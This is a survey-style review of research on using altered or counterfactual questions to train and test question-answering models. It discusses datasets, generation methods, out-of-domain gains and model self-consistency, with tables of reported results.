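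Suppose a passage says that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the rainforest to spread, and the question is "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" The passage doesn't answer this question, but a model that overlooks "decline" will answer "the dinosaurs". Rajpurkar and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions meant to be unanswerable and found that 20% relied on an antonym, 9% on a negation and 21% on a changed name, number or date. Another 7% were in fact answerable.

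A program can generate unanswerable questions by swapping words, but it can't guarantee that the result has no answer. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English*, estimate that about 20% of the questions they generated were wrongly labelled. For example, changing "more" to "less" in a question about whether more people in Kathmandu drink coffee or tea left it answerable, because the change only reversed the comparison. Their program tries to skip questions of this kind, which programs that flip comparisons to change the answer look for.

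In *To Answer or Not to Answer?*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022) used generated questions in a linked loss, a method they call span-based contrastive learning. They translated each answerable question in SQuAD 2.0 into three languages and back, and kept the version that differed most from the original as its paraphrase. The dataset already contained an unanswerable counterpart for 18,541 of the questions. For the other 68,280, a program made one by adding or removing a negation, replacing a word with its antonym, or swapping one name for another of the same kind.

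One of their passages says that Nintendo originally planned to release the video game *Twilight Princess* in November 2005. The original question asks for the planned year, and the altered question asks the same about "Australian Princess", which doesn't exist. BERT reads the question and passage together, so its vectors for "2005" depend on the question. Ji and colleagues join the vectors of the first and last words of the answer into one longer vector *z*. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the vectors for the same words when the model reads the paraphrase and the altered question, the loss is

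*L*<sub>span</sub> = −ln [exp(cos(*z*, *z*⁺)/*τ*) / (exp(cos(*z*, *z*⁺)/*τ*) + exp(cos(*z*, *z*⁻)/*τ*))]

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and *τ* controls how strongly the loss responds to small differences between cosines. If the paraphrase and altered question are equally similar to the original, the loss is 0.69. If the paraphrase's cosine with the original is 0.9 and the altered question's is 0.8, the loss falls to 0.13 at *τ* = 0.05, the value they chose, and to 0.64 at *τ* = 1.

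This loss only separates the vectors. The ordinary loss teaches the model to abstain by training it to choose "no answer" for the altered questions. The two losses had equal weight.

The method raised exact match on SQuAD 2.0's development set for all six models tested. The smaller version of BERT gained most, rising from 73.4 to 75.5, while the larger version of RoBERTa went from 86.1 to 87.0. Each result appears to come from a single run, but chance probably doesn't explain gains of this size. In Gautam and colleagues' experiments, models trained without extra questions varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points between runs.

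Ji and colleagues also added the generated questions as ordinary examples, with these results for the smaller BERT in exact match:

| Training | Answerable | Unanswerable | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 70.3 | 74.8 | 73.4 |
| With paraphrases | 72.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| With altered questions | 67.1 | 87.7 | 74.0 |
| With both | 66.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Span-based contrastive learning | 72.5 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

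With plain augmentation, adding more paraphrases made the model answer too many unanswerable questions, while adding more altered questions made it abstain too often. The linked loss improved both scores.

The overall figures are less reliable. Half the development questions are answerable, so the overall score should be close to the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions. For training with altered questions, that average is 77.4, but the reported overall score is 74.0. The average is also higher than the 74.2 reported for span-based contrastive learning. Adjusting how readily a model abstains could raise an overall score above the average, but it wouldn't normally lower it by three points. At least one figure in that row is probably wrong, so the claim that the linked loss beats plain augmentation overall is in some doubt.

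The quality of the altered questions also mattered. CRQDA is a more elaborate model for writing questions. Adding its questions as ordinary training examples gave a score of 75.8, slightly better than the linked loss with simple word swaps. Using them in the linked loss raised the score only to 76.1.

SQuAD 2.0 measures whether a model abstains at the right times on average. Ji and colleagues designed their loss to teach a model to answer an original question and abstain on its altered version, but they did not test whether their model did this.

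### Before, after and during

In *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers mark every event in 3,200 two-sentence news passages, write questions about the order of events, and choose all the events that answered each question. The workers then changed the time relation in a question, for example from "after" to "before", so that it had a different set of answers.

For the passage "He ate his breakfast and went out," the answer to "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" is "went". But a model could get this right by choosing the only event not mentioned in the question. If "after" becomes "before", the question has no answer in the passage, and the same shortcut fails.

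A program can't label these questions by picking the events that weren't in the original answer, because an event that didn't happen after breakfast might have happened during it rather than before it. The passage also might not make the order clear. The workers therefore had to answer each altered question from scratch. About half of the 21,200 questions they wrote were alterations.

Training on SQuAD 2.0 does not seem to prepare a model for these changes. In an example from Ning and colleagues, a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 gave the same answer, "a landslide", when asked what happened before a woman was trapped, while she was trapped and afterward. They then trained several models on TORQUE. The table shows results on the test set, which includes three standard questions per passage, asking what had happened, what was happening and what would happen.

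| | F1 | EM | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.2 | 39.8 | 23.6 |
| BERT-large | 71.9 | 45.9 | 29.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 72.6 | 45.7 | 29.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.2 | 51.1 | 34.5 |
| Human | 95.3 | 84.5 | 82.5 |

Consistency here is the share of groups in which every question scored at least 80 on F1, so small mistakes in a list of events were allowed. Even so, the best model met this standard in only about a third of the groups. The human scores come from one of the researchers, who answered 100 questions.

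These models had already trained on thousands of altered questions, so having pairs in the training data was not enough to make them consistent. More data of the same kind might not have helped much, since RoBERTa-large did almost as well with half the training set. With a tenth of the training set, it marked every word as "not an answer".

TORQUE does not show how much the altered questions helped, because Ning and colleagues did not train a model on the originals alone. They also did not report separate scores for questions with no answer, so it is unclear whether models failed more often by giving an answer when there was none or by choosing the wrong events.

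Newer models still have trouble when a passage tells events out of order. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on pairs of events in which one came before the other. Gemini's accuracy was 45.0% when the passage described the earlier event first and 21.4% when it described the later one first. For DeepSeek, the figures were 54.3% and 41.5%. When the passage described the later event first, about three-quarters of the wrong answers from three of the models followed the order in the text. Flipping the question would not expose this shortcut, as with DROP's questions about the order of events.

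## Does the benefit reach datasets that the altered questions were not made from?

Researchers who report that altered questions "transfer" may have run either of two tests. Some add the questions to another benchmark's training set and check whether scores on that benchmark rise, as Ho and colleagues did when they added HieraDate to DROP. The model still trains on the benchmark's own questions, so this is not an out-of-domain test and gives little evidence about performance on unfamiliar data. Others do run an out-of-domain test: they train a model on one dataset and its altered questions, then test it on a different dataset without further training.

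A test on a dataset that the altered questions were not made from is harder to pass. A model that has only learned the phrases in a flipping program's word list can do well on more questions from that program, but it gains nothing on a dataset that other people wrote in different words.

When an out-of-domain score rises, the altered questions may have helped only by making the training set bigger. To find out, researchers have to compare training on the altered questions with training on an equal number of ordinary ones, and few have done so.

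### Questions built from a retriever's near misses

In *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021) altered questions from Natural Questions. One original question asks who captains the Richmond Football Club, and the answer is Trent Cotchin. A program sends the question to REALM, a retriever and reader trained together, which returns several Wikipedia passages with a possible answer from each. The program keeps the wrong answers, such as Jeff Hogg. A version of T5 then writes a question that the wrong answer fits, in this case "Who captained the team in 1994?"

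Unlike a flipping program, which changes the question and then works out the answer, Paranjape and colleagues' method starts with the answer. This guarantees that an answer exists, but the question may not match it. T5 therefore wrote 15 questions for each passage and answer, and six reading models tried to answer them. The method kept only questions for which at least five of the six models gave the intended answer, then chose the one that differed from the original question by the fewest words. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about a quarter of the examples were still faulty.

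Very few of these questions are flips. About half of the changes replace the person or thing the question is about, another 30% change what it asks about them, and only 1% are negations.

Paranjape and colleagues trained T5 on 90,000 original questions, with and without 90,000 altered ones. For comparison, they used the same question writer to make 90,000 questions from the original passages and 90,000 from random Wikipedia passages. The table shows exact match (EM) on TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions; BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions written by experts; and AdversarialQA, which contains questions people wrote to make a reading model fail.

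| Training data | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | BioASQ | AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions only | 70.9 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 50.6 | 35.9 | 27.0 |
| With questions from the same passages | 70.8 | 67.7 | 10.8 | 42.7 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| With questions from random passages | 71.1 | 74.3 | 12.9 | 45.5 | 32.6 | 23.3 |
| With altered questions | 70.2 | 79.9 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 28.9 |

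The altered questions raised the score on four of the five unfamiliar datasets, including by 7 points on BioASQ, but slightly lowered it on Natural Questions. The last three training sets are equal in size, so the altered questions were clearly better than the other generated ones. But the other generated questions hurt performance, so they are a weak baseline. A comparison with 90,000 more questions from real users would be more informative, but Paranjape and colleagues did not make one.

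The generated sets differ in how their answers were chosen, as well as in how closely they resemble the originals. REALM used the original question as input when choosing answers for the altered questions, so its answers tended to be of the right type. For the other two sets, a separate model picked likely answers from the passage without any question as input.

Gains were mostly larger when the system had to find its own passages. Training REALM on the altered questions raised its EM from 26.8 to 32.3 on TriviaQA and from 14.3 to 16.9 on SQuAD. Training it on questions made from random passages gave 29.9 on TriviaQA, about 2.5 points less than the altered questions. Paranjape and colleagues report a TriviaQA gain of up to 6 points over the next-best method, but that is the gain over no augmentation. The altered questions may also suit REALM unusually well, because they come from its own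 near misses.

### Questions written by larger language models

*CATfOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) kept the retrieval step but used larger language models to write the questions. Each prompt contained one original passage, question and answer, followed by a related passage, and the model wrote a question and answer for the new passage. A language model then removed questions that the passage couldn't answer, and a vote among three models restored some that it had removed by mistake. In a manual check of 50 examples per model, fewer than 5% of those from LLaMA and Flan-UL2 were wrong, compared with about 20% from the earlier method.

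Sachdeva and colleagues added the questions to SQuAD and trained the smaller version of RoBERTa. The table shows EM for the earlier method and the three best of the six language models, averaged over three runs. NewsQA's questions are about CNN articles.

| Questions added | Number | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.0 | 39.1 | 48.2 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 47.9 |
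| Earlier method | 87,000 | 85.5 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 50.5 |
| LLaMA | 47,000 | 84.9 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 51.7 |
| GPT-NeoxT | 44,000 | 84.8 | 47.0 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 53.2 |
| Flan-UL2 | 71,000 | 85.4 | 45.4 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 43.0 | 51.3 |

Scores on SQuAD hardly changed, so testing only on SQuAD would not have shown the effect. Scores on four of the other datasets rose by between 2.6 and 9 points, and NewsQA scores barely changed. A sixth test used SQuAD questions with a distracting sentence added to each passage. EM on this test rose by 1 to 1.5 points with the three language models in the table and fell slightly with the earlier method.

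Before augmentation, RoBERTa scored 39.1 on TriviaQA, nearly three times T5's 13.7 in the earlier study, although RoBERTa is the smaller model. A format mismatch probably lowered T5's score, so its 1.7-point gain on TriviaQA is hard to interpret.

The training sets differed in size here too. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone in the first row and on a much larger set in the others, and Sachdeva and colleagues did not try adding the same number of ordinary questions. Size can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-NeoxT's 44,000 questions helped more on average than the earlier method's 87,000. But the new questions also brought new passages and new ways of asking, either of which could help on an unfamiliar dataset.

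RoBERTa was never trained on Natural Questions, but the model that wrote the questions in the earlier method was. Some of the 4.3-point gain on that dataset may therefore come from questions that imitate its style.

Many of the questions are more than small alterations. "How many aircraft did Britain produce in 1940?" became "How much food was produced in Britain during the war?" Overlooking a single word can make a model fail on a flip, but not on these two questions. The results are therefore better evidence for adding related questions than for training on pairs.

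The added questions also made RoBERTa's confidence more informative. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from RoBERTa's probabilities whether its answer was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer from TriviaQA, the classifier ranked the correct one higher about 58% of the time for the original model and 75% after training with LLaMA's questions. A system could use such a classifier to withhold doubtful answers on unfamiliar material.

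### Equal cost and equal numbers

Altering a question usually takes less work than writing one. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) asked how much this matters. They took about 4,000 yes/no questions from BoolQ and had crowd workers change up to four words to reverse each answer, then had other workers check the results. This produced about 17,000 questions, with each original grouped with its altered versions.

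If writing a new question costs 1 and altering one costs *r*, then *C* groups of *c* questions cost

*b* = *C* × (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an altered question and estimated $0.60 for a new one, so *r* is about a third. A group of four then costs as much as two new questions, and a budget that would buy 1,500 new questions buys 750 groups, or 3,000 questions.

They trained the larger version of RoBERTa on various selections and tested it on 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading dataset that the model had not trained on. At equal cost, with *r* at a third, the groups of four did about 5% better on MultiRC and 10% better on the contrast set Gardner and colleagues made for BoolQ. But with only 260 MultiRC questions, an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

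Most of the advantage disappeared when the training sets were the same size. Khashabi and colleagues kept the total at 3,700 questions and varied the size of each group, meaning an original question and its altered versions, from one to four, so the number of originals fell from 3,700 to 951. Group size made no difference on two of the three test sets. An altered question was about as useful for training as a new one, so altering questions is a good way to save money but doesn't produce better training data per question.

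One of their other comparisons looks more favorable. They also trained RoBERTa on all 9,727 questions in the altered collection's training set, about as many as in BoolQ's own. This is how accuracy compared:

| Training data | MultiRC | BoolQ | BoolQ contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 86.1 | 71.1 |
| Groups of altered questions | 76.5 | 78.6 | 69.3 |
| Both | 78.8 | 85.5 | 76.4 |

The altered collection gave a better score on the unfamiliar dataset, MultiRC, but worse scores on BoolQ and its contrast set. Oddly, training on altered questions helped least on a test made of altered questions. The difference on MultiRC is 16 answers, and the two collections differ in other ways. Workers had to keep altering a question until a trained RoBERTa had low confidence in the correct answer, and several people verified each question. The gain might therefore come from harder questions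 with cleaner answers rather than from the pairing. The last row has about twice as many questions as the other two.

Paranjape and colleagues compared training sets of equal size on BioASQ. The model had trained on some of BioASQ's own questions, so this wasn't an out-of-domain test, but it does show how altered questions compare with real ones. F1 was 42.9 with 1,000 real questions and 41.7 with 500 real and 500 altered ones. It was 45.9 with 2,000 real questions and 44.6 with 1,000 of each. Replacing half of the real questions with altered ones lowered F1 by a little over a point, while adding 1,000 altered questions to 1,000 real ones raised it by 1.7 points. That gain is useful when real questions are scarce, as they are in medicine.

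The strongest contrary evidence comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared models trained on SNLI examples that included crowd workers' edits with models trained on similar amounts of unedited data. The edits did not help the models generalize better, and they could make a model less robust on challenge examples, which researchers design to defeat known shortcuts. Huang and colleagues conclude that editing through standard crowdsourcing does not appear to be an effective way to collect training data.

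This result agrees with the equal-numbers result on BoolQ better than the two papers' titles suggest. Neither study found that an altered example was generally worth more than a new one. They differ in emphasis because Khashabi and colleagues count the savings and Huang and colleagues don't. The finding that edits can reduce robustness is more serious, and it fits Joshi and He's explanation that narrow edits teach a model to ignore useful features the edits don't change.

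The edited SNLI data showed no advantage over the same number of new human-written examples, which also raises doubt about the larger gains from generated questions. Neither of the studies reporting those gains made this comparison in its out-of-domain tests. Still, questions generated by a program cost almost nothing per example, so they would be worth having even if they only matched an equal number of human-written ones.

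### Edited passages for training a small model

*CoffeQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) holds the number of examples equal from the start and edits the passage instead of the question. If a passage gives one city as the answer, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, picks another city and rewrites the passage to support it. The question stays the same but the correct answer changes, so a model that ignores the passage gets at least one of the two examples wrong.

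Kehelella and Dutta use these pairs for distillation, in which a small model (the student) is trained to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In one experiment, the teacher was T5-large and the student was a version of T5 less than a third of its size. In the other, the teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and the student was one with 1.5 billion. They trained the student on between 16 and 256 examples. The baseline used only original examples, while their method used half as many originals, each with its edited version.

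Some edited passages don't work as intended, so a filter scores each one with the teacher. If *Q* is the question, *C*′ the edited passage, *A*′ the new answer and *L* the teacher's loss, the score is

[*L*(*A*′ | *Q*, *C*′) / *L*(*A*′ | *Q*)] / (F1 + *δ*)

F1 compares the teacher's own answer with *A*′, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the loss is 4 nats without the passage and 0.8 with it, so the ratio is 0.2. If the teacher gives the new answer, F1 is 1 and the score is about 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.3, so the filter keeps the pair. If the teacher's answer matches only partly and F1 is 0.5, the score doubles to about 0.4 and the filter rejects the pair.

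For the out-of-domain test, the student learned from Natural Questions and then answered questions from DROP, DuoRC (about film plots) and RelationExtraction (simple facts from Wikipedia). Averaged over the three datasets and all training sizes, F1 rose from 53.4 to 54.5 for T5 and from 57.1 to 57.8 for Qwen2.5. These are small gains, and the results for Qwen2.5 depend on the number of examples:

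| Test set | F1 with 16 examples | EM with 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 49.6 → 48.6 | 35.0 → 37.6 |
| DuoRC | 41.7 → 41.0 | 36.6 → 36.7 |
| RelationExtraction | 85.3 → 84.7 | 76.4 → 77.1 |

With 16 examples, the pairs lowered the score on all three datasets, perhaps because eight different questions offer too little variety for pairs to help. With 128 examples, the scores rose, but the only sizable gain was on DROP, at 13 of the 496 questions.

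The baseline may also make the method look better than it is, because it used the examples on which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta show that these are the worst to learn from. With 100 examples from the least certain third of the data, average F1 on the five datasets used for training was about 66. With examples from either of the other thirds, it was 72 to 73. On the same five datasets, the pairs raised T5's average from 66.4 to 69.3. Choosing easier examples seems to have helped more than adding edited passages, and there is no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

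The student models improved more on test passages in which the researchers had replaced the answer than on unfamiliar passages. These replacements were much like the changes made in the training data. F1 on the edited passages rose by 2.8 points for T5 and 4.3 for Qwen2.5.

### A higher score without fewer shortcuts

Even a fair out-of-domain gain doesn't prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024) measured out-of-domain performance and shortcut reliance separately. They divided SQuAD's development questions by whether a shortcut would work, for example whether the answer lies close to a word from the question. They defined a model's reliance on the shortcut as the difference in EM between the two groups, adjusted for chance.

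They then trained BERT on SQuAD with three methods for removing shortcuts, none of which uses altered questions. Resampling repeats examples from the smaller group until the groups are equal. LearnedMixin trains the main model alongside one that relies on the shortcut, so that the main model learns what the other can't. Confidence regularization makes the model less certain on examples that the shortcut solves. They tested out-of-domain performance on AdversarialQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

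| Training | Average reliance on six shortcuts (EM points) | Average change in out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | |
| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | +2.33 |

LearnedMixin reduced reliance on shortcuts the most, but it also lowered out-of-domain scores the most. Confidence regularization left reliance almost unchanged on average but raised out-of-domain scores. When Mikula and colleagues used it against the shortcut of picking answers near question words, reliance on that shortcut rose from 8.6 to 9.7 points, but F1 on Natural Questions also rose by 7.5.

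A likely reason is that datasets share shortcuts. If answers tend to lie near question words in both SQuAD and Natural Questions, a model that stops relying on this pattern loses the extra points it gained from it on both datasets. Mikula and colleagues found that RoBERTa models trained on other datasets often relied on the same shortcuts as the model trained on SQuAD. The TriviaQA model relied on them far more than the SQuAD model, with an average gap of 9.0 points compared with 2.8. Of the three other models, only the AdversarialQA model relied less than the SQuAD model on every shortcut for which the SQuAD model exceeded the human level.

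So the gains from generated questions could come from wider knowledge or more varied wording, even if the model still relies on shortcuts. A model could also lose a shortcut and show no gain. Altered questions from an unfamiliar dataset give a more direct test, and Paranjape and colleagues used the Quoref contrast set for this. They took the original questions that T5 answered correctly and counted how often it also answered the altered version correctly. The share rose from 44.9% to 48.9% after training on altered Natural Questions. It rose by 4.2 points on AmbigQA and by 1.2 on AdversarialQA. These gains are smaller than the 5 to 7 points they mention in their text, but they suggest that some of the sensitivity to small changes carries over.

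### What the successes have in common

All the question-answering studies that found out-of-domain gains filtered their altered examples with reading models, a language model or human checkers. Only Kehelella and Dutta tested the filter itself. Pairs that passed it generally gave larger gains, most clearly with 32 to 128 examples. A very strict filter limit of 0.1 left almost no gain, and limits of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best.

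However, correct answers are not enough to improve out-of-domain scores. In the T5 experiments on Natural Questions, the questions from the original passages had the fewest errors (21%, compared with 25% for the altered questions) but lowered out-of-domain scores the most.

The quality of the edits also depends on the task. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three language models edit texts in six languages so that a classifier would change its prediction. The edits succeeded for 73% to 92% of texts in topic identification, but for only 34% to 51% in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The most common fault was copying. Training on the edits gave mixed results, and Wang and colleagues attribute the limited gains to imperfect edits. Replacing a few words can turn a sentence about travel into one about health, but reversing an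 inference or the answer to a question requires a more exact change.

The target datasets resembled the training data in format, but not always in subject. Models trained to copy short answers from passages got better at doing so with other passages, and models trained on yes/no questions improved on other yes/no questions. Some of the largest gains were on BioASQ, whose biomedical questions are very different from Wikipedia trivia. For GPT-NeoxT, Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the gains to medical papers in the model's own training data. They suggest that results on NewsQA did not improve because its questions often require facts from several sentences, while questions modelled on SQuAD rarely do.

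Altered questions can help even when the original training set is large, since the gains in *CATfOOD* came from adding them to all of SQuAD. But the benefit doesn't keep growing with the number of altered questions. When Paranjape and colleagues added two, three or four altered versions of each question instead of one, out-of-domain scores changed little or fell slightly. On HotpotQA, EM was 53.4 with one version and 51.8 with four. They suspect that faulty questions and patterns introduced by the question writer begin to outweigh the benefit of the extra questions.

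Sachdeva and colleagues report in *CATfOOD* that more diverse questions gave larger gains. Varied edits do seem to matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Across its seven sets of added questions, the correlation between the average gain in EM and the difference in meaning from the original questions is only about 0.35. With so few sets, that could easily be chance. Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 generated equally diverse questions by this measure, but the average gains were 3.0 and 4.1 points, respectively.

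Training on one kind of change at a time is a better test. Paranjape and colleagues trained T5 on altered questions that changed only the person or thing in question, or only what the question asked about it. Training on either kind improved results on the other in their own generated test questions, and they conclude that narrow edits did no harm, unlike in the SNLI experiments by Joshi and He. But on the Quoref contrast set, both narrow versions did worse than the model trained without any altered questions. That model answered 44.9% of the set's altered questions correctly, compared with 40.5% and 43.1% for the narrow versions and 48.9% for the model trained on the full mixture. The narrow training sets were also smaller, with 52,000 questions instead of 90,000, but a smaller set should only have reduced the gain, not caused a loss.

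Flipped comparison questions are even narrower, since HieraDate replaces just ten phrases about births and deaths. None of the studies that found out-of-domain gains trained on these questions alone. Their results support adding a broad mixture of altered questions, which might include flips.

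## Can large language models write altered questions, and do they answer them consistently?

A large language model can make many changes that a flipping program can't, because the program makes only the changes someone has listed for it. However, someone has to check what the model writes and work out the new answers.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, write new versions of two datasets whose altered examples people had written. The datasets were DROP, with its contrast set, and CondaQA, the negation dataset with edited passages. Ravichander and Marasović had helped create CondaQA.

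In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a musician owns but spares his guitar and car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterward. A scope edit changes what the negation applies to, so the guitar burns and only the car survives. An affirmative edit removes the negation, so both burn. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation without changing the answer.

For DROP, Gill and colleagues generated temporal edits, which change the order of events in the passage, and compositional edits, which add a reasoning step to the question. In one human-written compositional edit, the original question asks how much more a Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The altered question compares a 2016 sale with the 2007 and 2008 sales combined.

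They did not generate flips, such as changing "shortest" to "longest". People had made such changes in some of DROP's contrast sets, but the data doesn't record the type of each edit, so Gill and colleagues could not reliably pick out the flips for comparison.

### Instructions for people made poor prompts

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that crowd workers had received. At best, 4 of 16 CondaQA questions and 10 of 16 DROP questions met the original guidelines.

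They then wrote new prompts and had the model produce eight questions for each passage. They kept the first question that passed a series of checks, each made by another call to a language model. A CondaQA question had to be about an implication of the negated statement, without repeating the negation. A DROP question had to draw on more than one part of the passage, ask only one thing and require no outside knowledge. Questions for both datasets also needed an answer of a permitted type, such as a number or a span.

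Scope edits took more steps. The model first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then rewrote the sentence to change that answer.

One of the researchers judged about 100 examples of each type from the final prompts.

| Output | Valid |
|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 72.8% |
| DROP questions | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase edits (CondaQA) | 96.5% |
| Affirmative edits (CondaQA) | 98.2% |
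| Scope edits (CondaQA) | 88.6% |
| Temporal edits (DROP) | 86.0% |
| Compositional edits (DROP) | 65.0% |

The model was least reliable at compositional edits, the only ones in the table that alter the question. Results had looked better in small trials with the same prompts, where 13 of 16 compositional edits and all 16 DROP questions were valid.

Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written examples without knowing which was which. For paraphrase edits, they preferred the generated versions more often than the human ones (32% to 19%, with the rest ties). For compositional edits, they preferred the human versions (34% to 19%). Gill and colleagues think the generated edits did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more closely.

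### Were the generated questions easier?

Five models answered DROP questions and their compositional edits. A model's consistency is the share of pairs in which it scored above 0.8 F1 on both questions.

| Model | F1, human-written | F1, generated | Consistency, human-written | Consistency, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 28 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 34 | 60 |
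| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 60 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 22 | 44 |

Every model did better on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, but the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from DROP's ordinary test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The generated questions therefore seem about as hard as typical DROP questions, and easier than the DROP questions for which people had written compositional edits. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which would have removed some of the confusing ones. They did not apply this filter to the human-written questions.

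On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models answered every question in a group correctly more often in the generated version than in the human-written one. Llama did so for 51.2% of the human-written groups but only 36.4% of the generated ones, and fell from first place to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models.

Llama's drop appeared in tests where each model answered questions about all four versions of a passage in one conversation. When each version had a separate conversation, Llama scored almost the same on the human-written groups (27.9%) and the generated ones (27.3%). The two sets still ranked the models differently, with GPT-4o rising from last to third, but each set had only about 44 groups, so a single group could change a model's score by more than two percentage points.

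### Using generated questions for training

Gill and colleagues did not train a model on their questions. They suggest that imperfect generated data may still help in training, although it is unacceptable in a benchmark. Difficulty also matters less in training, since an easy question can still teach a model to use a word it had ignored.

A training question needs a correct answer, but the validity check did not cover this. It counted a compositional edit as valid if the edit added a reasoning step. An edit could therefore pass with a wrong answer, or fail and still make a good training question.

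They therefore paid people to answer the questions. Generating the text cost far less than crowdsourcing it, but 1,242 answers cost $1,744, or about $1.40 each. At three answers per question, labelling a set the size of HieraDate's training flips would cost about $37,000. A flipping program labels them for almost nothing, so there is little reason to use a language model to swap "born first" and "born later". A language model is more useful for changes that no short rule covers, particularly if code can calculate the answer or several models can vote on it, as in *CATfOOD*.

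A model trained on generated questions may also learn patterns specific to the generator. GPT-4-Turbo's CondaQA questions averaged 18 words, compared with 27 for those written by people, and 9 of 50 sampled questions generated for DROP paraphrased questions already in the dataset.

### Asking the same comparison both ways

Large language models still fail many human-written contrast sets. On the DROP contrast sets, o3-mini answered every question correctly in 53.5% of the groups and Llama 3.3 70B in 35.5%, compared with 39.0% for the model that Gardner and colleagues tested in 2020. These failures include arithmetic mistakes as well as contradictions.

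Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers. They asked 16 models pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another, and the same question with the films swapped. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. The models had to recall the facts without a passage to read, and they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

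The facts came from an existing collection about people, places, books, films, songs and news articles. Arcuschin and colleagues kept fairly obscure items whose values they could find in at least two web sources. They also required a minimum gap between the two values being compared, such as two years for release dates. ChatGPT-4o then removed ambiguous questions and any pair whose two questions could have the same answer without contradiction, which left 4,834 pairs.

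One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed this filter and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. Filtering greatly reduced the models' rates of contradiction, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the dataset and from 0.04% to 13.5% in the final version.

A model that doesn't know a date may contradict itself by chance. To find systematic contradictions, Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

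1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of the 20 responses gave the same answer.
2. Across all questions of that type, such as those asking which film came out later, the share of yes answers was at least five points away from 50%.
3. The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this general preference.

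A model could still meet these conditions by chance. If it guessed on every response to a pair, at least 15 of the 20 answers would match about 4% of the time, and about 2% of the time they would match in the preferred direction. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore took the eight models with the lowest rates and collected 100 responses to each question in the pairs they had counted. On average, 76% of these pairs still met the conditions.

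| Model | Pairs with a systematic contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without instruction training | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
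| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to later ones. Newer models in the table were not always more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about four times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, although their accuracy was similar.

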